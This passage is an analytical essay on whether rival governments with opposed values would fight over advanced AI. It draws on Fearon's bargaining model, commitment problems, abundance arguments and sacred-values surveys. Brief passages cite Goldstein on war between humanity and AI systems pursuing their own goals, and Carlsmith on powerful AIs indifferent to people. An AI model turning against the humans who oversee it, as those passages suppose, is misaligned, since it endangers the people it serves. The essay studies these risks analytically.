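Some values are satiable, meaning a modest share of the world's resources can satisfy them almost completely. Others are insatiable, meaning more resources always help. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Their goals seem compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but they conflict if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

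Suppose there are 100 objects, and it takes one unit of energy to paint an object and one unit to cut it into a cube. The table shows when two such people come into conflict.

| One person wants | The other wants | Energy available | Do they collide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 objects red | All 100 objects cubic | 200 units | No. Every object becomes a red cube. |
| All 100 objects red | All 100 objects cubic | 100 units | Yes. Each object painted leaves another uncut. |
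| 10 objects red | 10 objects cubic | 100 units | No. Together they need only 20 units. |
| All 100 objects red | 10 objects cubic | 100 units | A little. The first person gives up 10 red objects. |
| All 100 objects red | All 100 objects blue | Any amount | Yes. No object can be entirely both. |

A person who wants to change everything in the universe can always use more energy, so there will rarely be enough for two such people. Grace makes an exception for people whose goals are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future.

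More energy doesn't help when one person wants something to be red and another wants it to be blue. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar case, in which Annie and Bob both consider worship supremely important but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie's values look more like Bob's than Claudia's, but she probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia. So we can't reliably judge how much is at stake between two groups by how similar their values look.

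The two governments in the invented case, one religious and one liberal, resemble the red and blue pair because each wants its own rules to apply everywhere. If each cared only about how its own citizens lived, both could have what they wanted. The difference lies in how widely a group wants its values to apply, not in whether those values are religious or secular. A monastery that needs only a few fields may follow the same scripture as a movement that must convert everyone.

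### Would reflection bring people together?

Grace and colleagues raise one objection to their own argument: people might largely agree about what is good if they thought about it for long enough. Many moral disputes depend on facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they predict different consequences, and advanced AI could help them find out who is right. Someone who was sure that people would eventually agree would hardly mind who won the race. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and pursuing it.

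Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree with those readers, arguing that people now agree mostly about things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will have to decide what to use them for. Reflection might even drive people further apart. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten meters, but not after a hundred miles.

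They also argue that if there are objective moral truths, people may find them so strange that they refuse to act on them, and if there are none, nothing would lead people with different starting points to the same conclusion. To converge, even two committed classical utilitarians would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences is best to produce. And many people don't want to be guided by what they would think after endless reflection. Someone buying a birthday present may suspect that a perfectly impartial version of themselves would give the money to strangers, and buy the present anyway. Carlsmith calls convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

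These are good reasons to doubt that everyone would end up with the same ideal. But Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold, which is a demanding test. Two groups could fail it and still value each other's futures at 0.5, which most people would greatly prefer to a war. So their argument doesn't show that thoughtful people would find each other's futures catastrophic.

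A bigger problem with the reply from reflection is timing. A war could start long before anyone had finished reflecting, and people who expect a hostile AI within months wouldn't be reassured to know that their descendants might agree in a thousand years. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is meant to avoid the delay by having an AI work out in advance what people would conclude.

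People who doubt that others will converge on their values may conclude that they should seek power themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill advise against this, because a person with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still have only a ten-millionth. That person would do better to assume that broad agreement is possible and help humanity survive and reach it. The advice is less convincing for a state, because a government about to finish an advanced AI may hope to go from a fifth of the world's power to nearly all of it.

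### Would abundance leave enough for everyone?

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 2018 talk, and again in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), that rapid growth would make greed pointless. Suppose two sides each own half of the world's resources, and each side values every doubling of its own resources equally. A side's gain is then the logarithm of how many times richer it becomes.

Suppose two sides start with equal wealth, and each side's gain is the logarithm of how many times its wealth multiplies. If AI makes the world 1.5 times as rich, an equal split gives each side 1.5 times what it had, a gain of ln 1.5, or 0.41. A side that takes 90 percent ends up with 2.7 times what it had, a gain of 0.99, which is more than twice as much. If AI instead makes the world a thousand times as rich, an equal split gives each side a gain of ln 1,000, or 6.9, while a 90 percent share gives a gain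 of ln 1,800, or 7.5, which is less than a tenth more.

The difference matters if greed is risky. Suppose a side that tries to take 90 percent might fail and be left with only what it started with. In the world that grew by half, the attempt is worthwhile unless the chance of failure is above 59 percent. In the world that grew a thousandfold, an 8 percent chance is enough to make it a mistake. A war could easily leave both sides worse off than when they started, which further strengthens the case for sharing.

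Drexler recognizes that some people want status or power over others, which growth can't supply to everyone, and that states also fight because they fear each other. He thinks countries could be secure even if some were much richer than others, but says this needs more study.

The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues in *The Mirage of Abundance* (forthcoming) that AI cannot end scarcity, so conflicts of interest will continue and people will still have reasons to misuse AI. He builds on the economist Fred Hirsch's idea of positional goods. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal 2025) defines these as scarce goods with a fixed or nearly fixed supply. Tyssedal's examples include pristine nature, urban housing, attractive jobs and high status. In *What will be scarce?*, MIT FutureTech also expects advanced AI to change what is scarce without ending scarcity.

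Even a world a thousand times richer has room for only one set of universal laws, so the authority to decide how everyone must live stays scarce, and Drexler's arithmetic doesn't help the two governments. The arithmetic also gives a different answer when values are insatiable. If a side values every extra unit of resources equally, 90 percent of the enlarged total is worth 80 percent more than half of it, and the attempt is worthwhile unless the chance of failure exceeds 44 percent.

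Abundance might even make values matter more. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that people who already have all they can use for themselves will spend the rest on whatever they still want more of. For some this would be charity, and for others an ideology or shrines to themselves. So far, great wealth has had only a modest effect on charitable giving. Billionaires donate about $50 billion a year, around 6 percent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 percent return.

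Drexler's argument is strong when people are fighting over land, oil or money. It might also apply to some quarrels that people call moral but are really about who gets what. It applies much less to a group that already has enough and objects to how others live.

### Will anyone gain that much power?

The variance argument fails at its second premise if no group ever gets the power to impose its values. Yann LeCun, in the podcast arguments that Koçak and colleagues analyzed, predicted that breakthroughs in AI will spread quickly through the industry and that nobody will keep a decisive advantage for long. If he is right, the winner of the race would have a few good years of business before the losers caught up.

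In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a future in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome that would be very bad.

Even a small chance of a decisive advantage can account for most of the stakes. Suppose a group would lose 0.9 if its rival gained such an advantage, but only 0.02 if the rival finished first without gaining one. If finishing first gives the rival a 5 percent chance of a decisive advantage, the group's expected loss is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 0.064. That is about three times the loss if a decisive advantage were impossible, but it is still small. Anyone who thinks the stakes justify a war must therefore believe that a decisive advantage is fairly likely, which is a claim about technology and economics, not morals.

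Power could also be too concentrated without a single winner. A coalition could build the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, and a group outside the coalition would be no safer than under a lone dictator. Carlsmith warns that a world with many powerful AIs would still be bad for people if none of the AIs cared about them. One reader replied that population growth also fills the world with people who don't share one's values, without seeming to make anyone worse off. Eight billion people with different aims can trade and obey the same laws. This suggests that a balance of power would keep the stakes low as long as every group has something to offer or can defend itself.

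### Real and perceived stakes

The replies so far concern the real stakes, which are how much worse off a group would be, by its own values, if its rival won. Nobody knows the real stakes before a conflict, so leaders have to act on the perceived stakes, which are how much worse off they think their group would be.

The stakes a government perceives can differ greatly from the real stakes. The religious government might put the stakes at 0.9 because it expects the liberal one to close its churches. If the liberal government in fact planned to leave believers alone, the real stakes might be 0.2. But the religious government would order an attack based on its estimate of 0.9, and would discover its error only by losing. An accurate estimate by the liberal government wouldn't help much, because either side can start a war alone.

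Several errors could lead a government to overestimate the stakes. It might judge its rival by the rival's most extreme doctrine, for example by assuming that every utilitarian in office would replace humanity with pleasure machines. It might also overestimate the chance of a decisive advantage. Koçak and colleagues found that forecasts account for much of the disagreement they measured, so two advisers with identical morals could give a president very different estimates of the stakes. Treasury Secretary Bessent's warning about a Chinese victory expressed a belief that the stakes are enormous, which may or may not be correct.

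People could also fail to notice that the stakes are high. There would then be no fight, and one group might lock in a future that the others would have hated. The variance argument would be correct, but the result would be a quiet takeover rather than a war. Even a complete refutation of the argument would not prevent a war between governments that still believed it.

Perceived stakes can also fall without any change in the technology. Drexler observes that people see their interests differently when their view of their options changes, so a government that came to expect thousandfold growth might stop treating the race as a struggle for survival. It would still have to believe that its rival planned to share the gains. A promise to leave other countries alone is easy to make before the AI is finished, and afterwards nobody may be strong enough to enforce it.

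## When would groups fight over AI instead of making a deal?

High stakes alone don't explain a war. War kills people and destroys wealth, so both sides would be better off agreeing to its likely result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) wrote that the central puzzle about war is why wars keep happening despite these losses. He set aside leaders who are irrational or who profit from a war while others suffer the losses, and asked why rational leaders who take the losses into account would ever fight.

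### Why some deal should always beat fighting

Fearon imagines two people dividing $100. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average ($50 − $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

The same reasoning works for any two sides, A and B. Let *V* be the value of the stakes, assumed equal for both sides for simplicity and measured in the same units as the losses from war. Side A wins a war with probability *p*, and the war causes losses of *a* to A and *b* to B.

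- A expects *pV* − *a* from fighting. A peaceful share *x* of whatever is in dispute is worth *xV* to A, so A accepts any share from *p* − *a*/*V* upward.
- B expects (1 − *p*)*V* − *b* from fighting, so B will let A have any share up to *p* + *b*/*V*.

The shares between these two limits make up the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is (*a* + *b*)/*V*.

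Suppose the religious and the liberal government from the earlier example have equal chances in a war that would cost each of them 20. If *V* is 100, as in Fearon's example, the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7. If *V* is 1,000 and the costs stay the same, it runs only from 0.48 to 0.52. Higher stakes narrow the range but don't eliminate it as long as war costs something. So high stakes alone don't make two groups fight, however much they hate each other's values.

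A narrow range leaves less room for mistakes. Fearon considers three obstacles that could keep leaders from reaching a deal within it: they may hide what they know, they may be unable to trust each other's promises, or the prize may be impossible to divide. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) argues that these obstacles are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly decides which disputes end in war.

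### Hidden strength and bluffing

Suppose each government puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, so at least one is overconfident. If *V* is 100, each insists on a share of at least 0.4, and a deal can satisfy both. If *V* is 1,000, each insists on at least 0.58. Those shares add up to more than the whole, so the same overconfidence now rules out every deal.

The two sides could correct such errors by sharing what they know, but Fearon explains why they often don't. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan, while Japan, which had much better intelligence, had a chief of staff who thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct Russia's estimate by announcing how good its army was, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and revealing its plan of attack might have ruined the plan.

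Leaders also bluff about how much an issue matters to them. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and a state with no intention of fighting would have said the same thing. To be believed, a government may have to take a step that a bluffing government would avoid, such as mobilizing its troops, but that step can itself make war more likely.

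AI will probably make strength harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that a side might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps writes that much of the important progress is in private code, data and computing clusters, which outsiders can't easily see.

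The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a war between people and AI systems with their own goals. Some of his reasons for expecting miscalculation, such as the possibility that machines and people reason very differently, don't apply to two human governments. But he also argues that there is no obvious way to turn a score on an AI test into a chance of winning a war, and that applies to governments too.

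Governments would also have reasons to mislead each other about AI. A government might exaggerate its progress to win concessions, or hide it for fear of being attacked. Proving a capability can also make it useless, since a government that demonstrates a cyberweapon shows its rival which weakness to repair.

There are also reasons to expect less miscalculation. Fearon suggests that if both sides worry about hidden intrusions into their military computers, both may lose confidence in their own plans, which would mildly favor peace. Spying could also help. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that American security will be too weak to stop China from following technical developments in US projects.

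Kreps hopes that advanced AI will improve forecasting. Rivals could simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, which might bring their expectations closer together. She therefore thinks quick and fairly open development would be safer than a long period of uncertainty. Her argument assumes that governments can observe roughly how advanced their rivals' AI is. If they can't, faster development would give them less time to find out.

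Better information also helps only if the truth is reassuring. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) notes that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it learned what he wanted. A few days before the war, Britain's foreign secretary wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the East. If the religious government got proof that its rival planned to impose liberal rules everywhere, it too might give up on a deal.

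### Promises that a stronger side could break

Even two sides that know everything about each other may fail to make a deal if one of them will soon be strong enough to break it or demand new terms, and cannot credibly promise not to. This is called a commitment problem.

Suppose the liberal government is about to finish its AI, and both sides expect this to cut the religious government's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.3. A war would still leave each side 20 worse off. If the religious government attacks now, it can expect 0.5*V* − 20. If it waits, the liberal government can then expect 0.7*V* − 20 from a war and won't keep any deal that gives it less. That leaves at most 0.3*V* + 20 for the religious government.

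| Stakes (*V*) | Attack now | Most it can count on if it waits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 50 | Wait |
| 200 | 80 | 80 | No difference |
| 1,000 | 480 | 320 | Attack |

The religious government attacks if 0.2*V* is greater than 40, that is, if its expected loss of power times the stakes exceeds the total cost of the war. At stakes of 1,000, both governments would prefer a permanent equal split, worth 500 to each, to a war worth 480 to each. The liberal government might offer that split sincerely. But once its AI was finished, it could expect 680 from fighting, so it would have a strong reason to ask for more, and the religious government can foresee this.

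This can happen even if the religious government doesn't fear an invasion. Fearon stresses that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. He cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

The example makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Each government acts as a single person, has the same stakes, and is indifferent between a gamble and a sure thing of equal average value.
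- Both know the odds and the costs, and the costs don't depend on the stakes.
- They divide the prize once, after the AI is finished, and the liberal government has nothing useful to hand over before then.
- If the religious government waits, it gets the best terms its rival would honor. With worse terms it would have even more reason to attack.

Powell reaches a similar condition in a model where the sides bargain repeatedly over a stream of benefits. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits and both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining side attacks when the shift in the odds, multiplied by 1 − *d*, is larger than *d*. For a shift of 0.2, it attacks if war would destroy less than a sixth of what is at stake. In the example, war destroys 40 percent of a prize of 100 but only 4 percent of a prize of 1,000, so Powell's condition also predicts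 an attack only over the larger prize.

#### Why AI might shift power suddenly

The speed of a power shift matters as much as its size. A rival that gains power slowly can make up for each year's gain with a concession that year, but one that gains it all at once may be unable to offer a large enough concession beforehand. Goldstein thinks AI could cause a sudden shift, because new abilities sometimes appear abruptly and because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He is writing about machines overtaking humanity, but a state would face the same problem if its rival's AI were improving that fast.

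Some deals could shift power. Powell mentions the Golan Heights, control of which in 1967 affected how strong each side would be in later disputes. Similarly, if one government lets its rival buy a million advanced chips as part of a settlement, it may face a stronger rival at the next talks. Goldstein makes the same point about a compromise that allows limited self-improvement by AI, since it would also allow a limited gain in power.

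An advantage from striking first can also make promises worthless, even if neither side is growing more powerful. Suppose that at stakes of 1,000 a surprise attack raises the attacker's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.55. Each side now needs at least 0.53 of the stakes to refrain from attacking, so no split can satisfy both. At stakes of 100, each would need only 0.35, so a deal is possible. Fearon doubts that this problem has often caused wars by itself, and he finds no leader who reasoned this way even in July 1914. He thinks it mostly makes other problems worse. A cyberattack that could disable an enemy's defenses, but would only work once, might tempt a side to strike first.

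#### Why the shift might be smaller than feared

Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that even superintelligence would give a state little power to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet no great power can safely invade it. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs almost simultaneously, in an operation nobody could test in advance. New weapons also require factories and trained soldiers, so a brilliant design wouldn't change the balance of power overnight.

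Rendall and colleagues are less confident. They suggest that people trying to work out whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The argument from nuclear weapons is strong for AI roughly within human understanding, but much weaker for AI far beyond it.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the actual pace of progress. Some beliefs would favor peace. China might be content to let the United States finish first and then copy the technology, so an attack would destroy something it hoped to use. IAPS also notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Leaders who don't expect AI to cause a great shift in power have no reason to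 start a war to prevent it.

#### Could AI make promises binding?

AI might also solve the commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could allow countries to make binding commitments. If the liberal government could build an equal split into its AI in a way that nobody could later undo, the religious government would choose the split, worth 500, over a war worth 480.

The religious government would first have to check that the promise had really been built into the AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (also in Kreps and colleagues) argue that military and civilian AI are so intertwined that inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets. The government would also have to decide before the AI was finished whether to attack, and an AI capable of enforcing a treaty might not exist by then.

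### Can an AI have only one set of values?

Some prizes seem impossible to share. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince would become king of Spain, a position only one person could hold. An AI that ran the world might also seem impossible to share, because it would have to follow somebody's values.

An AI's values are easier to divide than a throne. A single system could apply religious law in one country and liberal law in another, much as a bank applies different tax rules in different places. It could also weigh both sides' values in each decision. Two governments could share control of one system, so that neither could change it without the other's consent. Because software is easy to copy, each government could instead run its own AI in its own territory.

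Dividing the AI doesn't help much if a group wants its rules to apply to everyone, because half the world may then be worth much less to it than half of *V*. Suppose each government values ruling half the world at 300, ruling all of it at 1,000, and a war at 480 as before. Both would rather fight than accept an equal division. The bargaining range would be wider than in the basic example for groups with satiable values, which gain little from more control once they have enough.

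Even the two governments that would rather fight than divide the world would do better to toss a coin for the whole prize, which is worth 500 to each. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid destructive wars. Powell makes the general point that a lottery with the same odds as a war is always better than the war, because it avoids the losses from fighting.

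After the toss, the government that lost would get nothing if it kept its word, while a war would still be worth 480 to it as long as the winner's AI was unfinished. Powell concludes that the obstacle is the inability to make binding promises, and that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war. If he is right, the case for expecting war gains little from the claim that an AI can have only one set of values, and much more from the claim that nobody could trust a rival to honor a compromise.

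Fearon suspects that disputes usually become indivisible because of politics at home. Two royal houses could in theory have taken turns on the Spanish throne, but this would have broken so many conventions that neither country would have accepted it. A government that has told its citizens for years that the rival's way of life is evil may be unable to persuade them to accept a jointly controlled AI. This is especially likely if the citizens hold sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other material goods.

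### Would a war over AI also cost more?

In all these examples, the stakes rose tenfold while the costs of war stayed at 20. The results depend heavily on that assumption, because whether the groups fight depends on how costly war is relative to the stakes. If the costs also rose tenfold, to 200 for each side, the bargaining range at stakes of 1,000 would again run from 0.3 to 0.7. The government that expected its power to decline would get 300 from attacking and could count on up to 500 by waiting, so it would keep the peace.

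War might well be more destructive when the stakes are higher, because states usually commit more soldiers and weapons when they have more to lose. A war over AI could also kill the engineers and destroy the chip factories and power stations that made AI worth fighting over. If it were between nuclear powers, it could kill most of the people whose future was in dispute.

The losses from war might also not grow in proportion to the stakes. A ruined city is the same loss whether the war is about a border or about the next million years. For a group that cares mainly about the distant future, the losses would keep pace with the stakes only if war risked human extinction or a lasting collapse. Mueller notes that some ways of attacking an AI project would also take very few resources, though the victim's response could still cause large losses.

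Fearon describes a crisis between nuclear powers as an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and the risk of war grows the more both sides care. A government that expected permanent rule by people it abhorred would accept a very high risk. A government that cared much less would have reason to claim the same, and its rival would have to guess whether it was bluffing, as Germany had to in 1914.

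## Do opposed moral values make real conflicts more likely or harder to settle?

Opposed moral values seem to make conflicts harder to settle, especially when one side demands that the other live by its rules. The evidence that opposed values start wars is weaker, because most wars that seem to be about morality were also about power, and some groups adopted moral language only after the fighting began. Nobody has fought a war over AI's values, so the evidence comes from disputes about land, religion, political systems and, in one case, a new technology.

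### When offering more makes a deal worse

In Fearon's bargaining model, people weigh what they would give up against what they would get. If one side finds a deal slightly unattractive, the other can usually add money until it agrees. But experiments with Israelis and Palestinians suggest that adding money makes some people more opposed to a deal.

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports a survey of 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or a smaller Islamist ally. The researchers asked participants whether they would ever compromise on the main issues, however great the benefit to their people. Among the settlers, 46 percent said that Jews may never give up part of the Land of Israel. About four in five refugees said the same about their right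 to return to their former homes, and 54 percent of the students said it about both that right and Jerusalem. The researchers called these people "moral absolutists". The other participants also opposed compromise but did not rule it out.

Each participant then read one of three versions of a peace deal, assigned at random. For one group of settlers, the versions were:

- **Basic deal:** Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees, and there are two states.
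- **Deal with money:** The same, and the United States pays Israel a billion dollars a year for 100 years.
- **Deal with a symbolic concession:** The same as the basic deal, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

The concession in the third version had little practical value for Israel, since the basic deal already let it refuse all refugees.

Extra benefits made the non-absolutists less hostile to the deals, as the bargaining model predicts, but made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Palestinian students reacted the same way when the deal included a billion dollars a year for Palestine, or 1,000 dollars a year for each family. Some versions instead offered a life free of war and terrorism, which also backfired.

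Symbolic concessions by the other side worked much better. Among absolutist students, they cut the odds of intense anger and disgust roughly in half. If 30 percent would otherwise have reacted that way, about 18 percent would after the concession. Among absolutist settlers, intense support for violence fell to about a quarter of its former level, although the statistical evidence for this result was weaker than for the others. Participants did not think the concessions made a deal more likely to succeed, so they apparently cared about the gesture itself.

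These were answers to a questionnaire about imaginary deals, and people may not act as they say they would. Leaders, who do the negotiating, may also be more flexible. In 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, told the researchers "let Israel apologize for our tragedy in 1948", and said that negotiations over the right of return could follow. He seems to have seen an apology as a condition for bargaining rather than a substitute for it.

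Most people on both sides of a conflict may also want things that a deal could give them. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* evaluated 256 possible agreements using representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians. Both groups valued 55 of them above the status quo. The most popular ones included freedom of movement, prisoner releases, and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. So a bargaining range can exist even when a conflict involves many sacred values. But an agreement that pleases most people can still enrage a minority, and a few hundred armed opponents may be enough to wreck it.

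### A technology that became sacred

A technology can become sacred in far less time than the thousands of years Jerusalem has been holy. The world learned of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz only in 2002. Seven years later, *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) reported that some Iranians treated the nuclear program as sacred.

That study was small and did not separate nuclear energy from nuclear weapons. A larger study, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010), recruited 1,997 Iranians online and asked 1,418 about energy and 579 about weapons. Fourteen percent of the first group said Iran should not stop developing nuclear energy no matter how great the benefits of stopping, and 13 percent of the second group said the same about weapons. Participants then rated a deal in which Iran and Israel would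 both give up their programs. Some versions added $40 billion for Iran, and others added a threat of more UN sanctions.

In the energy experiment, people who held nuclear energy sacred approved of the deal less, and expected it to make Iranians angrier, when money or a threat was added. Neither addition made any difference to the other participants, so the 40 billion dollars did not raise approval in either group.

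Neither the money nor the threat backfired in the weapons experiment. Dehghani and colleagues think this is because Iranians connect nuclear energy more closely than weapons with national dignity and religious duty. But only 75 people in that experiment held weapons sacred, and the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. The sample was mostly male and highly educated, and more than 40 percent lived outside Iran.

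Nuclear energy is the closest parallel to AI in this research. Both have civilian and military uses, and foreign governments may fear what either kind of program could become and demand that it stop. A state trying to persuade a rival to halt an AI project would naturally use tools such as money, access to chips and the threat of sanctions. If part of the rival's public saw a national AI as a matter of dignity or faith, these tools could strengthen opposition to a halt. That group might be small but influential. The Iranians with sacred values tended to be more religious and to feel closer to the regime.

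The parallel is imperfect because these Iranians considered having a technology sacred, whereas a dispute over AI values is about what the technology does. The difference could matter in negotiations. In 2015 Iran's government accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. It kept a smaller program, so it could tell its citizens that it had not given up any rights. A government that had promised to make AI uphold God's law everywhere might find it harder to compromise and still claim to have kept its promise.

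### How many people treat AI this way?

Some Americans already oppose AI in a way that resembles a sacred value. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked representative samples about several uses of AI. Between 6 and 44 percent opposed AI outright, depending on the use. Most of these opponents said evidence of benefits would not change their minds, which is close to the test the researchers used in Israel and Iran. The team invited participants back up to 573 days later for a task in which using AI was to their advantage. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42 percent less.

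Other surveys suggest that few people reject AI as a whole. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults on 940 occupations. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the school's AI Institute, reports that respondents supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with current AI, and 58 percent if AI did the job better and more cheaply. They still opposed automating a small group of jobs that included clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* reports that 39 percent of 1,000 Americans polled in early 2025 considered AI neither moral nor immoral, while 8 percent called it extremely immoral.

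Opinions on AI don't yet divide along the usual lines either. After a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concluded that AI "is not a polarized issue". *Conditional Values* (2026), an analysis of provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 country samples, found that general optimism about science and technology best predicted whether people thought AI was good for humanity. Secular reasoning was associated with a better opinion of AI in one type of respondent and, less certainly, with a worse opinion in another. We would expect a more consistent pattern if the world were already dividing into religious and secular camps over AI.

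All these surveys asked whether AI is good or whether people should use it. Someone who would never accept a robot priest may have no view on whose values a superintelligence should follow. Moral conviction about a technology also rarely leads to war. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that American news headlines moralized AI about as much as genetically modified crops and vaccines. Disputes over those have led to boycotts, bans and lawsuits, but very little killing. The surveys therefore give little reason to expect mass support for a war over AI today. But Iran's nuclear program shows that a government can help make a technology sacred to part of its public within a few years.

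### Do moral differences start civil wars?

Among pairs of governments and rebels at war, the share fighting over a religious claim rose from 3 percent in 1975 to 55 percent in 2015, according to Nilsson and Svensson in *What We Know*. Toft (2021), in *Getting Religion Right in Civil Wars*, also stresses how often religious divisions and grievances have become central to civil wars.

To measure how likely a religious dispute is to become a war, we also need to count the disputes that stayed peaceful, which these numbers leave out. Suppose a country has 1,000 religious movements, 20 of which take up arms, and 100 separatist movements, 10 of which do. Two thirds of its wars are then religious, but a separatist movement is five times as likely to fight as a religious one. The religious share also grew partly because the number of other wars fell.

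*Getting Religion Wrong* (Bormann, Cederman and Vogt, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing pairs of ethnic groups within countries, including pairs that never fought. It tests whether a group was more likely to rebel if it differed from the dominant group in religion or in language. In two of the four main analyses, language differences were associated with a higher risk of conflict than religious differences. In the other two, both were associated with more conflict, with no significant difference between them. Religious differences may therefore contribute to war, but apparently no more than language differences, which involve no disagreement about how people should live.

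They also question how Toft classified wars. She counts 41 civil wars between 1945 and 2014 as centrally religious, but in her own notes she describes the role of religion as ambiguous or disputed in 19 of them. One is the war in Iraq that began in 2003, in which former members of Saddam Hussein's secular party made up much of the early armed opposition before jihadist groups took over. But the comparison by Bormann and colleagues leaves out wars between members of the same religion, such as moderates and fundamentalists, who may disagree most sharply about values.

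Two groups can also differ in religion without either wanting to change the other. Isaacs (2016), in *Sacred violence or strategic faith?*, therefore tracked what 495 political organizations around the world said each year from 1970 to 2012. Religious rhetoric and violence often went together, but organizations that had used religious rhetoric in the past were no more likely to turn violent. Instead, organizations that had already taken part in violence were more likely to adopt religious rhetoric. Isaacs suggests they did so to find recruits and resources and to keep their members.

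### Do states fight over values or over power?

Isaacs's finding fits an old view of war, that power and fear drive conflict and states mostly invoke values to justify it to their citizens. On this view, no authority stands above states to protect them from each other. A neighbor strong enough to destroy a state is dangerous whatever it believes, because its government may change its mind or fall. A prudent state therefore arms and chooses allies according to who threatens it.

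This view explains many events that are hard to explain with a theory based on values. In the Thirty Years' War, Catholic France paid Protestant Sweden to fight the Catholic Habsburgs, and from 1635 fought them directly. The United States and Britain allied with Stalin against Hitler. Communist Vietnam invaded communist Cambodia in 1978, and communist China attacked Vietnam about two months later.

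The First World War is an especially strong example of a war in which alliances did not follow shared moral values. Britain, Germany and Russia were all Christian monarchies in 1914, and their three rulers were cousins. Republican France was allied with the tsar, the most autocratic ruler among the great powers. President Wilson declared that the world "must be made safe for democracy" in April 1917, more than two and a half years into the war and a few weeks after the tsar had fallen. Had he said so earlier, the claim would have been awkward because one of the main Allies was an autocracy.

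If the same is true of AI, the United States and China would race and threaten each other even if both were liberal democracies, because each would fear an AI that could disarm it. Ending their disagreement about AI values would then remove very little of the danger.

But governments don't judge threats by strength alone. Britain's nuclear submarines could kill millions of Americans, yet the United States supplies their missiles. The political scientist Mark Haas argued in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005) that leaders feel more threatened by a state the further its ideology is from their own. In the 1930s, for example, many British Conservatives saw the Soviet Union as a greater danger than Germany and resisted allying with the Soviets, while the British left was much keener on an alliance. Both groups faced the same balance of power, so something else must explain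 their disagreement.

John Owen, in *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2010), counted about 200 cases over five centuries in which a state used force to change or preserve another country's system of government. The cases cluster in periods when ideologies competed across borders, first between Catholics and Protestants, then between monarchists and republicans, and later among communists, fascists and liberals. Owen argues that a successful revolution abroad encourages sympathizers at home, so a government has reason to fear that a rival ideology will threaten its power even if the rival's army doesn't invade. But his list contains only interventions. To judge whether opposed ideologies make conflict more likely, we would also need to know how often states with opposed systems left each other alone.

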